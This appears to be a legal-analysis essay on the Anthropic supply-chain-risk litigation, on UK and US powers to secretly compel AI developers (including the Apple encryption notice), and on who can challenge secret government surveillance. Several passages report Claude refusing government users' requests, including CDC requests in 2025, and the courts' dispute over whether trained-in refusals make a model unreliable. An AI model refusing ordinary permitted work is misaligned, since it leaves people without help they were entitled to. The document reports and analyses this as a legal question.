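In the other case, the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the petition. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the department obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict". It did agree to hear the case quickly. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general,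 called the decision "a resounding victory for military readiness".

At the hearing on 19 May, two of the three judges seemed to accept that AI's unpredictability could justify the department's concern. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Gregory Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". The third, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, sharply criticised Hegseth's decision.

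The judges divided the same way on 25 September. Katsas wrote for himself and Rao that the department had "ample support" for finding a risk covered by the statute. His reasoning did not depend on a backdoor. He wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude during training so that the model will not perform tasks the company wants to prevent. For instance, it has disabled Claude from helping to make biological or nuclear weapons, and it trains the model to follow written principles that it calls a constitution. These restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". A recent dispute about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that the model would work as it needed.

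On this view, an AI developer can create a supply-chain risk by training its model to refuse some tasks, even if it does so openly and for good reasons. Anthropic complains in its later petition that the majority's rule requires no "evidence of hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

The text of § 4713 gives the majority some support. It covers risk from "any person", and the word "maliciously" describes only the introduction of an unwanted function. A company that trains a model to refuse requests manipulates, in an ordinary sense, how the product functions. Congress also chose broader words in 2018 than in the older statute, which suggests that it wanted to grant a broader power.

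But the Act refers to people who sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judges often read a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific terms before it, which here mostly describe hostile acts. If "manipulate" covers any deliberate design choice that limits a product, Congress hardly needed to mention sabotage. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and argues that Congress's own words point to different threats.

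The broad reading is a problem in practice because most developers train their models to refuse some requests. Nearly all developers could therefore be supply-chain risks, and the secretary would decide which ones to exclude. The Computer and Communications Industry Association's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) similarly warns of uncertainty for contractors. A secretary would still have to find that an exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would be enough. How much protection this gives depends on whether courts ask for evidence behind the finding, as Lin did. The D.C. Circuit concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", under either the Act or the Constitution.

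The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. The department had promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and its reasons, then given it a fair chance to contest them. On free speech, the majority found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for supporting more regulation of AI. Henderson dissented.

### The same facts, read differently

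The rulings differ partly because the two statutes are worded differently. To uphold the § 3252 designation, Lin would have had to accept that an American company with a Top Secret clearance was an adversary, or might act like one. The D.C. Circuit did not have to describe Anthropic that way.

But § 3252's narrower definition was only one of her reasons. Under § 4713, she could still have found retaliation, pretext and an unfair procedure. On those points, the courts disagreed mainly about what had happened.

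The two courts seem to have had the same incidents in mind. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, probably one of the occasions Katsas counted. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and that nothing suggested bad intent. It mattered to Katsas that the model had refused at all. Lin saw the episode about a military operation as a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software supplier, followed by Amodei's assurance to the department that the company had no objection, while the majority saw it as a dispute that had left the department uncertain about a system it was relying on in wartime.

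The two courts answered different questions. Lin asked whether there was reason to think Anthropic would betray the department, and found none. Katsas asked whether the department could be confident that Claude would do what it was told. An honest supplier can fail Katsas's test, and so can a model that makes mistakes.

The majority also appears to have given more weight to what Anthropic trains into Claude than to the two contractual limits that started the dispute. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing those limits on Claude Gov. If the department had broken them, it might have breached its contract, but the model would not have shut down. A refusal learned in training, however, does affect what the model does in use, and signing the "all lawful uses" clause would not by itself have removed it. The majority's account of the risk therefore fits poorly with its account of the cause,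 which was Anthropic's refusal of a contract term.

Each court is partly right about what caused the break. Hegseth's ultimatum on 24 February was about the clause, and he made it before Amodei's public refusal, which supports the D.C. Circuit. But he also made it after weeks of press coverage, and Michael wrote in his memo that the company's public statements had raised the risk. The refusal probably caused the break, but it is much less likely to explain why the government announced the break in such terms, extended it to agencies that regulate housing finance, and tried to stop private companies from dealing with Anthropic. Lin's case centred on those broader measures, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing the department's decision about its own supply chain.

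The courts' disagreement about notice is harder to explain by the difference between the measures. Section 4713 expressly allows an agency to postpone notice if an urgent security interest requires immediate action, and § 3252 does not require notice at all. But Lin held that obeying a statute does not excuse a government from due process. There was also little sign of urgency. The department had used Claude for about two years, reported no tampering to the court, and planned to keep using it for up to six months. In Hesai's case, the D.C. Circuit itself had wanted a specific reason before letting the department skip advance notice.

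### The case for the government

The department's best argument concerns reliability rather than sabotage. Soldiers who build a model into their planning need to know that it will perform any lawful task, and they may not have time to discuss what a contract means. They also cannot see everything that a company has trained a model to do. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, criticises Lin for giving too little weight to this "operational uncertainty". He agrees with her that the phrase "national security" cannot end judicial review, and he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. Thayer had filed the only outside brief supporting the department in the D.C. Circuit, against more than a dozen for Anthropic.

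Another supporter, Eastman (2026), in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*, takes the September ruling to mean that the department need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Few people would dispute that, and Lin did not. The disagreement is over whether the department needed a special security power to avoid that dependence. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement procedures but instead used a rarely invoked Act.

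The department told Lin that its ordinary powers would not deal with Anthropic as a subcontractor, whose model might reach military systems inside another company's product. This is a real problem, because many defence contractors build Claude into their products. Lin replied that Michael had not mentioned it in his memo, and that existing rules already seemed to restrict subcontracts with excluded firms. The department raised the point too late in the California case, but a better-prepared department could include it in the first memo.

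The department's concern about black boxes is also partly valid, since testing cannot cover every situation a model will face in a war. But the department gave Lin no evidence that its tests were inadequate, and the same concern applies to the models it would use in place of Claude. The concern justifies caution about AI in weapons generally, as Anthropic had argued.

### What remains undecided

Both rulings can be in effect at once. Anthropic remains excluded from the Department of War's supply chain under § 4713, while Lin's judgment removes the § 3252 designation and the wider boycott. Lin, a district judge in California, and the D.C. Circuit do not have to follow each other's rulings.

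On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, before either the same three judges or the full court. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, that he skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's. The request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

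The government had appealed Lin's preliminary injunction in April. Both sides asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

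## What can a government secretly order an AI developer to do?

The Department of War acted against Anthropic in public, so the company could respond publicly and challenge the action in court. Other laws let a government give a company an order and forbid it to tell anyone. Legislators wrote those laws with telephone companies, factories and inventors in mind, so much depends on whether an old definition covers a company that trains AI models. A government might want such a company to change a model's behavior or remove the safeguards that make it refuse some requests. It might also want the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who has them can run a copy without the company's help.

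### Britain's secret directions

For more than thirty years, section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 allowed British ministers to give telecoms companies directions in the interests of national security. No judge had to approve a direction. The minister could keep it from Parliament and forbid the company to disclose it. According to the *National Security Notice Code of Practice*, an earlier official guide, ministers used section 94 for civil emergencies and to acquire communications data (records of who contacted whom and when) in bulk. The government did not admit the bulk collection until November 2015. A year later the Investigatory Powers Tribunal held that the collection had breached the right to privacy until the government admitted it, partly because the public could not have known that ministers used the power in this way.

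The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 replaced part of section 94 with the national security notice. Under the Act's *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions*, a minister can order a telecommunications operator in the United Kingdom to take whatever steps the minister considers necessary for national security. These can include providing services that help an intelligence agency work "more securely or more effectively". The government's *Notices regime code of practice (accessible)* (2025) doesn't list every possible step, but it gives some modest examples, such as sending a message by a safer route, keeping a pool of trusted staff, or not doing something the company would otherwise have done.

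A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must approve each notice before the minister gives it. The commissioner reviews whether the notice is necessary and proportionate, applying the same principles as a court in judicial review. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the office, to approve the notice, and a second refusal is final. A minister can't use a notice mainly to obtain something that requires a warrant, such as the contents of someone's messages.

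A technical capability notice has the narrower purpose of making a company maintain the ability to help when officials later bring a warrant or a demand for communications data. Ministers can impose only the kinds of obligation listed in *The Investigatory Powers (Technical Capability) Regulations 2018* (2018), which Parliament approved. These include being able to remove encryption that the company itself has applied. A Judicial Commissioner must approve these notices too, but a minister can give them to companies abroad.

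### Is a chatbot a telecoms service?

A developer that runs a chatbot probably counts as a telecommunications operator. The Act covers services that help people create, manage or store communications sent over an electronic system, and its definition of a communication includes signals passing "between a person and a thing". A conversation with a chatbot over the internet seems to fit. The code says the definitions are deliberately broad, to keep up with new technology, but that they cover apps and websites "only insofar as they provide a telecommunications service". A company that only trained models and published the weights for others to run would have a good argument that it provided no such service.

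National security notices also apply only to operators in the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it is less clear whether an American developer with a London office is "in" the country for this purpose.

The Act does not expressly limit a national security notice to the service that makes the company an operator. Read literally, it would let a minister tell a chatbot company to give GCHQ a copy of its weights, or a version of its model that will help write hacking tools, since either might make the agency more effective. The code's words "only insofar as" suggest a narrower reading, under which the company's duties stop at its telecoms service. English judges are also wary of reading general words in security statutes broadly. In 2021, in the dispute that had earlier reached the UK Supreme Court over the ouster clause, the High Court held that ministers could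 not use such words to issue warrants covering a whole class of property. A developer fighting a demand for its weights would have a fair chance with the same argument, though no court has tested it on these notices.

The rule about warrants protects people's private data, but it would not prevent an order to make a chatbot give the public misleading answers, because no warrant exists for that. The minister would still have to satisfy the commissioner that the order was necessary and proportionate, and users' freedom to receive information would count against it. But the Act treats anything a notice requires as lawful for all purposes, so a user who later discovered the deception might have no claim against the company. Privacy International's *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice* warns that a notice could make a company send out false security updates. There is no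 public evidence that ministers have ordered anything like this.

Technical capability notices apply more easily to AI companies' data than to their models. A minister could probably use one to make a developer keep users' conversations readable. The same notice could hardly require the developer to train a model to stop refusing to explain how to make a weapon, because that refusal is not encryption.

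It is unclear how the notices apply to AI agents, because the regulations date from 2018, long before such agents existed. The notices also cover help with "equipment interference", the official term for hacking a device under a warrant. An agent that can already open files and send email on someone's computer would be a convenient way to carry out such a warrant, and a minister might argue that its developer must keep it available for that purpose. The developer would then have to make the agent work against one of its own users.

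### Silence and the 2024 amendments

A company that receives either kind of notice must not disclose its existence or contents to anyone without the minister's permission. The minister can enforce this duty by injunction, and the Act sets no end date for it. Against a company outside the United Kingdom, the minister can enforce it only for some technical capability notices, including those about interception but not those about hacking.

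The company can challenge a notice in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. It can also ask the minister to review the notice, and it does not have to comply until the review is over. Before deciding, the minister must consult a Judicial Commissioner and a board of technical advisers. The minister can confirm the notice only with the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's approval.

In 2024 Parliament made that review less useful to companies by barring them, while the review continues, from making any change to the service that would reduce their ability to help with warrants. Apple, for example, could no longer respond to a notice by asking for a review and launching stronger encryption in the meantime. Parliament did add one protection by making notices expire after two years unless a commissioner approves their renewal.

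The 2024 amendments also created notification notices, which require a company to tell the minister before it makes certain changes to its services. The same duty of silence applies. The minister can issue a notification notice without a commissioner's approval, but only to a company that has already helped with a warrant, authorisation or notice. A developer that had once handed over a suspect's chat history might therefore have to tell the Home Office before encrypting all its users' chats.

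### The notices to Apple

Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the keys to users' iCloud data on their own devices, so Apple cannot read the data even under a lawful demand. On 7 February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the Home Secretary had served Apple with a technical capability notice in January, requiring a general ability to read such data. Apple withdrew the feature in Britain in February (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The withdrawal did not give Britain access to the data of users elsewhere. Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that, according to a court filing from August 2025, the order covered iCloud customers anywhere in the world.

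Apple took a case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, and the Home Secretary asked the judges to leave the hearing off the public list so that nobody would know it was happening. In *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), Lord Justice Singh and Mr Justice Johnson called this a "truly extraordinary step" and refused. They listed the hearing without the parties' names and held it in private on 14 March.

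She also wanted to keep secret what the judges called the bare details of the case, namely that it existed, who was involved and what it concerned. The legal test strongly favoured her, because the judges had to accept her view of the danger unless it was irrational or contained some other legal error. Apple did not dispute the facts in her official's witness statement. The judges nevertheless ruled against her on 7 April. They gave their reasons in a private judgment, so outsiders could not see why the security claim had failed.

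The tribunal then planned a seven-day hearing for early 2026 on "assumed facts", according to Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge*. This would have let lawyers argue in public about whether a notice like the reported one would be lawful, while the government refused to say whether the notice existed. By then, Privacy International, the civil liberties group Liberty and two individuals had brought their own claim.

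In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for a "back door" into Americans' data. On 1 October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new notice in September, this time aimed at British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed. A government can thus end a case by replacing a notice before any court decides whether the original was lawful. The company then has to start again, as Apple did in July 2026.

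The Home Secretary still refused to confirm or deny that any notice existed. She had some success with this position outside the tribunal in February 2026, when the information regulator, the ICO, held in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the Home Office could refuse to say whether it had any information about the notice. But the ICO relied on an exemption for information about the security agencies, which applies whether or not disclosure would do harm.

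The tribunal had to consider harm, and held a further hearing on 17 September. The Home Secretary gave evidence that ministers and officials had consistently kept to the policy. But *The Times* had reported in 2025 that Home Office sources confirmed the order, and the *Financial Times* had quoted senior British officials about it. The Home Secretary replied that leak investigations had found no government source, but gave no details of the investigations. The Administrative Court Blog's *Hoisting the flag while briefing the press* (2026) points out that she also produced no assessment showing that the disclosures of April 2025 had damaged security.

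The judges found that ministers, senior officials or special advisers had authorised the briefings behind the stories, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*. The government had also let Apple discuss the matter with the US vice president, the attorney general and their staff, but had explicitly forbidden it to discuss the details with Congress, according to a letter from two members of Congress to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal (2026). Ministers who can lift a gag selectively can choose who takes part in the argument.

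On 19 November 2026 the tribunal confirmed that the Home Secretary had given Apple a technical capability notice. The judges wrote that "anyone with even a passing interest in this topic already knows" about it, and noted that Google's chatbot would give the answer. According to Crane (2026, *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case*), the tribunal decided that the Home Secretary had failed to show that confirming the notice's existence would damage national security.

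Like Judge Lin in California, the tribunal compared the government's claim with its conduct and found that they did not match. The result should encourage anyone who doubts that very deferential review can work, but the judges could reach it only because people had talked to newspapers. If an AI developer quietly obeyed a notice and nobody leaked it, judges would find it much harder to reject the government's claim that disclosure would alert its targets.

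The notice's contents remain secret for now. The tribunal accepted that publishing all the material would damage security, and will decide later how much can be published. A full hearing should take place in the first half of 2027. Stanciuc reports that Apple has five grounds of challenge and that the tribunal can hear two entirely in public. One is whether the power extends to interception outside the United Kingdom. The other is whether ministers can use it to regulate the security a company offers its customers. A ruling for Apple on the second ground would help AI developers who want to encrypt conversations.

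The government says the notice "simply requires" Apple to keep the ability to help police and intelligence agencies, as it has done for years. A spokesperson told Martin that elected governments and independent judges, not technology companies, should decide such matters. That is reasonable, but judges have had little opportunity to do so. Almost two years after the first notice, no court had ruled on whether either was lawful. Liberty (2026) cites an estimate by the consumer group Which? that Britain has 39 to 40 million iCloud users.

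### American powers

No single American law resembles the national security notice. The government would have to choose among several older powers, which impose quite different degrees of secrecy.

| Power | What it can compel | May the recipient speak? | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Priority for defence orders, and information about an industry | Generally yes, unless the work is classified | Federal courts, after the order |
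| Section 702 directive | Help in collecting the communications of foreigners abroad | No | The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court |
| National security letter | Customer and billing records | Not if the FBI certifies that disclosure would be dangerous | A federal court, if the recipient objects |
| All Writs Act order | Help in carrying out a court's own orders | Yes, unless the judge seals the order | The judge who issues it, then appeal courts |
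| Invention secrecy order | Silence about an invention in a patent application | No | The Secretary of Commerce, on appeal |

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to a power to commandeer a model. It lets the president require a company to accept national defence orders and fill them before anyone else's, and allocate materials, services and facilities. Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026, though the administration had apparently dropped the idea by the end of the same week, according to Lawfare. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argues that the legal answer depends on what the government demands, and that the Act's ambiguities help both sides.

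The government would have a fairly strong legal case if it demanded more of a service that a developer already sells. Its case would be weaker if it demanded a model without safeguards, because the company would first have to make one. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, a company may reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a customer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. A developer could argue that its usage limits are regular terms, and that it has never supplied its weights to anybody. The government would probably reply that its power to allocate materials and services is broader than its power to prioritise orders, and that the president can set conditions on allocations.

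Past use of the Act favours the developer. Governments have mainly used it for hardware and industrial capacity, not to make software companies remove safeguards (Business Today, 2026). Some experts told Grantham-Philips (*What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*) that using it this way against Anthropic would be unprecedented. The Supreme Court has refused to read a power over tariffs into the word "regulate", so judges might also hesitate to read a power to redesign a product into a statute about the order in which factories fill contracts.

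The Act has affected AI developers once already, when President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used its information-gathering power to make companies report on how they trained and tested their most powerful models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress extends them, so a developer's lawyers would first check whether the power behind any new order was in force on the date it was issued.

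Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act gives the government a better way to obtain conversations. Officials can direct a communications provider to provide all the help needed to collect the messages of foreigners outside the United States. The surveillance court approves the general rules each year but not individual targets. A developer that runs a chatbot probably qualifies as a provider, especially since 2024, when Congress extended the definition to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The developer can ask the court to set a directive aside, but the proceedings are largely secret.

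A directive could therefore make a developer hand over a foreign user's chats. The government could not easily use one to get the model's weights, because they are not anyone's messages. It is unclear how much "assistance necessary to accomplish the acquisition" covers, and the government might argue that it includes changing a product so that the chats can be collected at all. Congress set section 702 to expire in April 2026. A directive issued after that is valid only if Congress renewed the section or the court's approval from the previous year was still in effect.

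National security letters are much narrower. The FBI can send one without asking a judge, but the letter can demand only records such as a customer's name, length of service and billing details. It can't demand a model or the contents of a conversation. The gag on disclosing the letter is more important. The company may tell its lawyer, and if it objects to the gag, the government must go to court within thirty days to justify it. The judge must keep the gag in place if there is good reason to think that disclosure might endanger national security. A British company can't make the minister go to court in this way.

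The All Writs Act of 1789 allows federal courts to issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their jurisdiction. In February 2016 a magistrate judge in California used it to order Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of an iPhone used by one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino. Apple refused, arguing that the Act did not allow a court to force a company to weaken its own product, and that making it write code would violate its freedom of speech.

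Two weeks later another magistrate judge, James Orenstein in New York, refused a similar order in a drugs case. He thought Congress had considered giving the government this power and chosen not to. The government relied on a 1977 case in which the Supreme Court let a judge order a telephone company to help record the numbers a suspect dialled. But the telephone company already used such equipment in its own business, whereas Apple would have had to create something it considered dangerous. The FBI got into both phones without Apple's help, and no appeal court decided who was right.

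An AI developer therefore can't be sure what the government could order it to do under the Act. An order to retrieve a suspect's stored chats looks like the telephone case. An order to retrain a model to coax a confession out of a suspect would be closer to the iPhone case, though much more unusual. Either order would have to support an existing investigation or lawsuit, so the government could not use the Act simply to set policy for how a model behaves.

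Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can forbid an inventor to publish or discuss an invention if a defence or security agency thinks disclosure would be harmful. Breaking the order is punishable by up to two years in prison. Each order lasts a year, but the government can keep renewing it. About 6,000 were in force in 2022. An order could stop a developer from publishing a new training method, but it could not make the company change a model or hand one over. The Act applies to inventions for which someone has sought a patent, so a company can largely avoid it by keeping its methods as trade secrets, as many AI developers already do. The Invention Secrecy Act, the All Writs Act and the law on national security letters have no expiry dates.

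### Requests without orders

The commitments AI companies made in the White House accord of September 2026 are voluntary. A company that breaks one may face political consequences, but it has not disobeyed an order, and the commitments themselves give the government no power to demand model weights or order anyone to stay silent.

A government can still get more through voluntary cooperation than it could under the statutes. A British minister who wanted a developer to adjust a model could ask the company to do it. If the company agreed, no Judicial Commissioner would have to consider whether the change was necessary, and the tribunal would have no notice to review. The company would lose the legal protection that a notice provides, which is one reason a cautious developer might insist on an order.

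A request stops being voluntary when officials attach a threat to it. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held unanimously that the National Rifle Association could sue a New York regulator for allegedly pressing insurers to cut ties with it because of its views. An AI developer could bring a similar claim if officials threatened it over its model's outputs. But suing would mean fighting the government in public, and a company that has given in to a private threat may prefer to keep that secret.

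## Who can challenge a government's own secret use of AI?

People whose messages an intelligence agency feeds into its own AI model may never find out, whereas a company under a gag order at least knows about the order. A lawyer might suspect that an agency is using a language model to summarise her emails with clients abroad. Even if she is right and the practice is illegal, she has no letter or refusal to show a judge.

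Courts normally decide whether a claimant has standing before they consider whether the government broke the law. If the claimant lacks standing, the government never has to defend its security claim, however weak. It does not need to produce an affidavit like Sir Robert Armstrong's in the GCHQ case, and no judge will find mistakes in its file like those in the American file on Xiaomi.

### American courts want proof of injury

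On the day section 702 became law in 2008, lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged its rules for collecting foreigners' messages. The section did not allow the government to target Americans, but the American challengers often talked to foreigners whom the government might well target.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), five of the nine justices held that the plaintiffs had no standing because their injury was not "certainly impending". Justice Samuel Alito thought the injury too speculative because the government would first have to target the plaintiffs' contacts, choose section 702 over its other powers, get the surveillance court's approval, succeed in intercepting the contacts' communications, and pick up a conversation with one of the plaintiffs. Some plaintiffs had changed how they worked to avoid surveillance, but Alito wrote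 that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm.

At the hearing, someone suggested that the government could tell a judge privately whether it was intercepting these people's messages. Alito replied that a terrorist could then find out whether he was under surveillance by suing and seeing whether the judge dismissed the case. That is a serious objection to having a judge decide whether one person is under surveillance, but it does not apply to a ruling on whether the law itself is valid.

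Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, thought interception very likely. The government had already used an older law to intercept the communications of one lawyer's client, including some 10,000 telephone calls. Breyer's reading of the facts is more convincing, since an agency with the power, the technology and a strong motive to listen will probably do so. The majority answered that even if nobody could sue, that would not be a reason to let these plaintiffs sue.

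A few months later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents about its surveillance. One was a court order requiring a Verizon company to hand over its customers' call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a customer, so it could use the leaked order to show that the government had its records, which gave it standing to sue. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the programme was illegal.

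The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, tried to establish standing using documents the government itself had released. It challenged Upstream, a programme in which the NSA searches internet traffic on the main cables for messages to or from its targets. Wikimedia argued that its own traffic crossed every cable linking the United States to other countries, that the NSA monitored at least one of them, and that the NSA copied everything on a cable it monitored. The government did not dispute the first point. For the other two, Wikimedia relied mainly on one sentence in a declassified 2011 opinion, in which the surveillance court wrote that the NSA "will acquire" certain messages if they pass through "an international Internet link" that it monitors.

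The government replied that the phrase "international Internet link" had a classified meaning. In *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency/Central Security Service* (2021), Judge Albert Diaz of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit wrote that the phrase could conceivably be code for anything, but that its ordinary meaning was a sensible inference. The court held by two votes to one that Wikimedia had enough evidence of standing to go to trial. A different two-to-one majority, which also included Diaz, ended the case anyway because continuing would risk exposing state secrets. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in February 2023, according to the Knight Institute's *Wikimedia Foundation v. NSA*.

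Alito had pointed out in *Clapper* that some people could still challenge section 702, including companies ordered to help with the surveillance and defendants, whom the government had to notify if it meant to use evidence from the surveillance against them. The route for defendants was not working when he wrote. According to the Fourth Circuit, the Solicitor General, who represents the government in the Supreme Court, admitted an error over these notices later in 2013. Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn man who had pleaded guilty to a terrorism offence, received his notice only in 2014, when he was already in prison. In a ruling unsealed in January 2025, a federal judge found that the FBI had violated the Constitution by searching for his messages without a warrant, but she still let the government use the evidence.

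A lawyer who suspects that the government is using AI to read her emails would probably fail if she challenged it in an American court. Even if she could prove that the NSA had copied her emails, she would still have to show that it had used AI on them, and the government has published much less about how it analyses messages than about how it collects them. It would have to notify her only if it used the results against her in a legal proceeding.

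### The European court reviews the law itself

In *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights let five German lawyers challenge a surveillance law without proof that anyone had watched them. The lawyers accepted that the state could open mail and tap telephones, but objected that the authorities did not always tell people afterwards and that the law excluded the ordinary courts. The court allowed the case because the law affected everyone who used the post or a telephone, and because the right to privacy in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights otherwise risked "being nullified" by secrecy. The lawyers still lost, because the judges thought the German safeguards were good enough.

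The court's test now depends on whether a country's own courts and tribunals offer an effective remedy. Its registry explains in *Surveillance measures* (2025) that if they don't, anyone covered by a secret surveillance law can challenge it. If they do, claimants must show that their personal situation puts them potentially at risk. A government can therefore reduce the number of cases in Strasbourg by providing an effective remedy at home.

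According to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Secret surveillance in Russia violates the right to privacy*, Roman Zakharov was the editor-in-chief of a Russian publishing company and chaired a group that monitored press freedom. He complained that mobile networks had to install equipment giving the security services direct access to everyone's calls. Russia replied that a judge had to approve every interception. Zakharov produced official figures showing that in 2013 Russian courts granted 416,045 of the 420,242 requests made under one of the two relevant laws. One district court reported that it had never refused a request. In *Case of Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights held that the mere existence of such a law interfered with his privacy and that Russia had violated Article 8.

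British campaign groups brought a similar challenge after Snowden's leaks. They believed that British or American agencies had probably intercepted their messages, according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL). In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), the European court accepted that a state may intercept communications in bulk, but unanimously found that Britain's system violated Article 8. *Mass surveillance* (2025), by the European Court of Human Rights and the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights, lists the defects. Nobody independent of the government authorised the interception. Warrant applications did not describe the categories of selectors, the search terms used to pick out messages, and analysts could use selectors linked to a named person without prior internal approval.

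The victory had limits. The judges reviewed the system as it stood in November 2017, and by 2021 a Judicial Commissioner approved such warrants under new British legislation. The court's press release *UK surveillance regime* (2021) records that the judges also found, by 12 votes to 5, no violation in the rules for requesting intelligence from foreign agencies. The campaigners did not learn from the judgment whether anyone had read their messages.

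The court still takes these cases. In *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland* (2024), five Polish citizens complained that people who suspected they were under secret surveillance could not have its lawfulness reviewed in Poland. The judges unanimously found three violations.

The lawyer with the suspicious emails would do much better in Strasbourg than in Washington. She could argue that no published law tells people when an agency may use AI to read their messages or what safeguards apply. But a general surveillance law might cover the practice without mentioning AI, and the judges would then have to decide whether a rule written for human analysts gave enough protection.

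### Britain's tribunal assumes the facts

The method of assumed facts, which Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal planned to use in Apple's case, also helps people who only suspect surveillance. The judges first hear public argument on whether the alleged conduct would be lawful, then look privately at what the agencies actually did. A claimant doesn't need proof, but the allegation must be specific enough to argue about.

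The tribunal first ruled against an intelligence agency in February 2015. Liberty, Privacy International, Amnesty International and other groups had asked it to assume that GCHQ received their messages from the NSA. During the case, the government disclosed some of its internal rules for handling such material. The tribunal decided that the system had been unlawful until the public knew about those rules but was now lawful, so GCHQ could continue as it was. The case was still useful, because the rules would probably have stayed secret without it.

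Two more rulings that year concerned what GCHQ had done to particular people. In April the tribunal ordered it to destroy confidential legal material belonging to a Libyan claimant. In June it found that GCHQ had selected messages of the Legal Resources Centre in South Africa for examination without following the right procedure, and had kept another human rights group's messages longer than its rules allowed. The tribunal first named the second group as an Egyptian organisation, but corrected this to Amnesty nine days later.

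The tribunal tells people who lose only that it has made no decision in their favour, which can mean either that nobody watched them or that somebody did so lawfully. More than 600 people complained to it through a Privacy International campaign. In 2016 it held that they had to show they were potentially at risk of being watched, and that people outside Britain could not rely on the right to privacy. The European court disagreed about people abroad in 2023, because the interception would have happened in Britain.

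For years nobody could appeal against the tribunal's decisions. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled that the High Court could correct the tribunal's legal errors despite its ouster clause. By then Parliament had created a right to seek an appeal on points of law. A claimant who argues that a statute does not authorise a particular use of AI can therefore get an ordinary court's view, even if the facts remain secret or assumed.

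The assumed-facts method suits AI quite well. The tribunal could assume that GCHQ gives every message it intercepts to a language model and ask whether the Investigatory Powers Act allows that. But someone must first think of the allegation, and the best allegations in 2015 came from Snowden's documents.

### Officials who can look inside

Inspectors with access to the agencies are the people most likely to discover an unlawful use of AI. In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's staff examine records and interview officials, with advice from a panel of technical experts. The Commissioner must tell a person about a serious error that affected them, and that they can go to the tribunal, if it is in the public interest for them to know. This is one of the few ways someone could learn about secret surveillance without a leak. But an error counts as serious only if it caused significant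 prejudice or harm, and a breach of human rights is not enough by itself.

Judicial Commissioners approve warrants. When they decide whether a warrant is proportionate, they can ask how the agency will examine the data, but they do not approve the software itself. An agency generally does not need a new warrant to use a different model on data it already holds.

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examines the intelligence agencies' policy, spending and administration, and can investigate operations only in limited circumstances. The prime minister can keep sensitive passages out of its reports. Its staff have also worked for the Cabinet Office, part of which the committee oversees. In May 2025 its chair, Lord Beamish, warned that it badly needed more staff and money.

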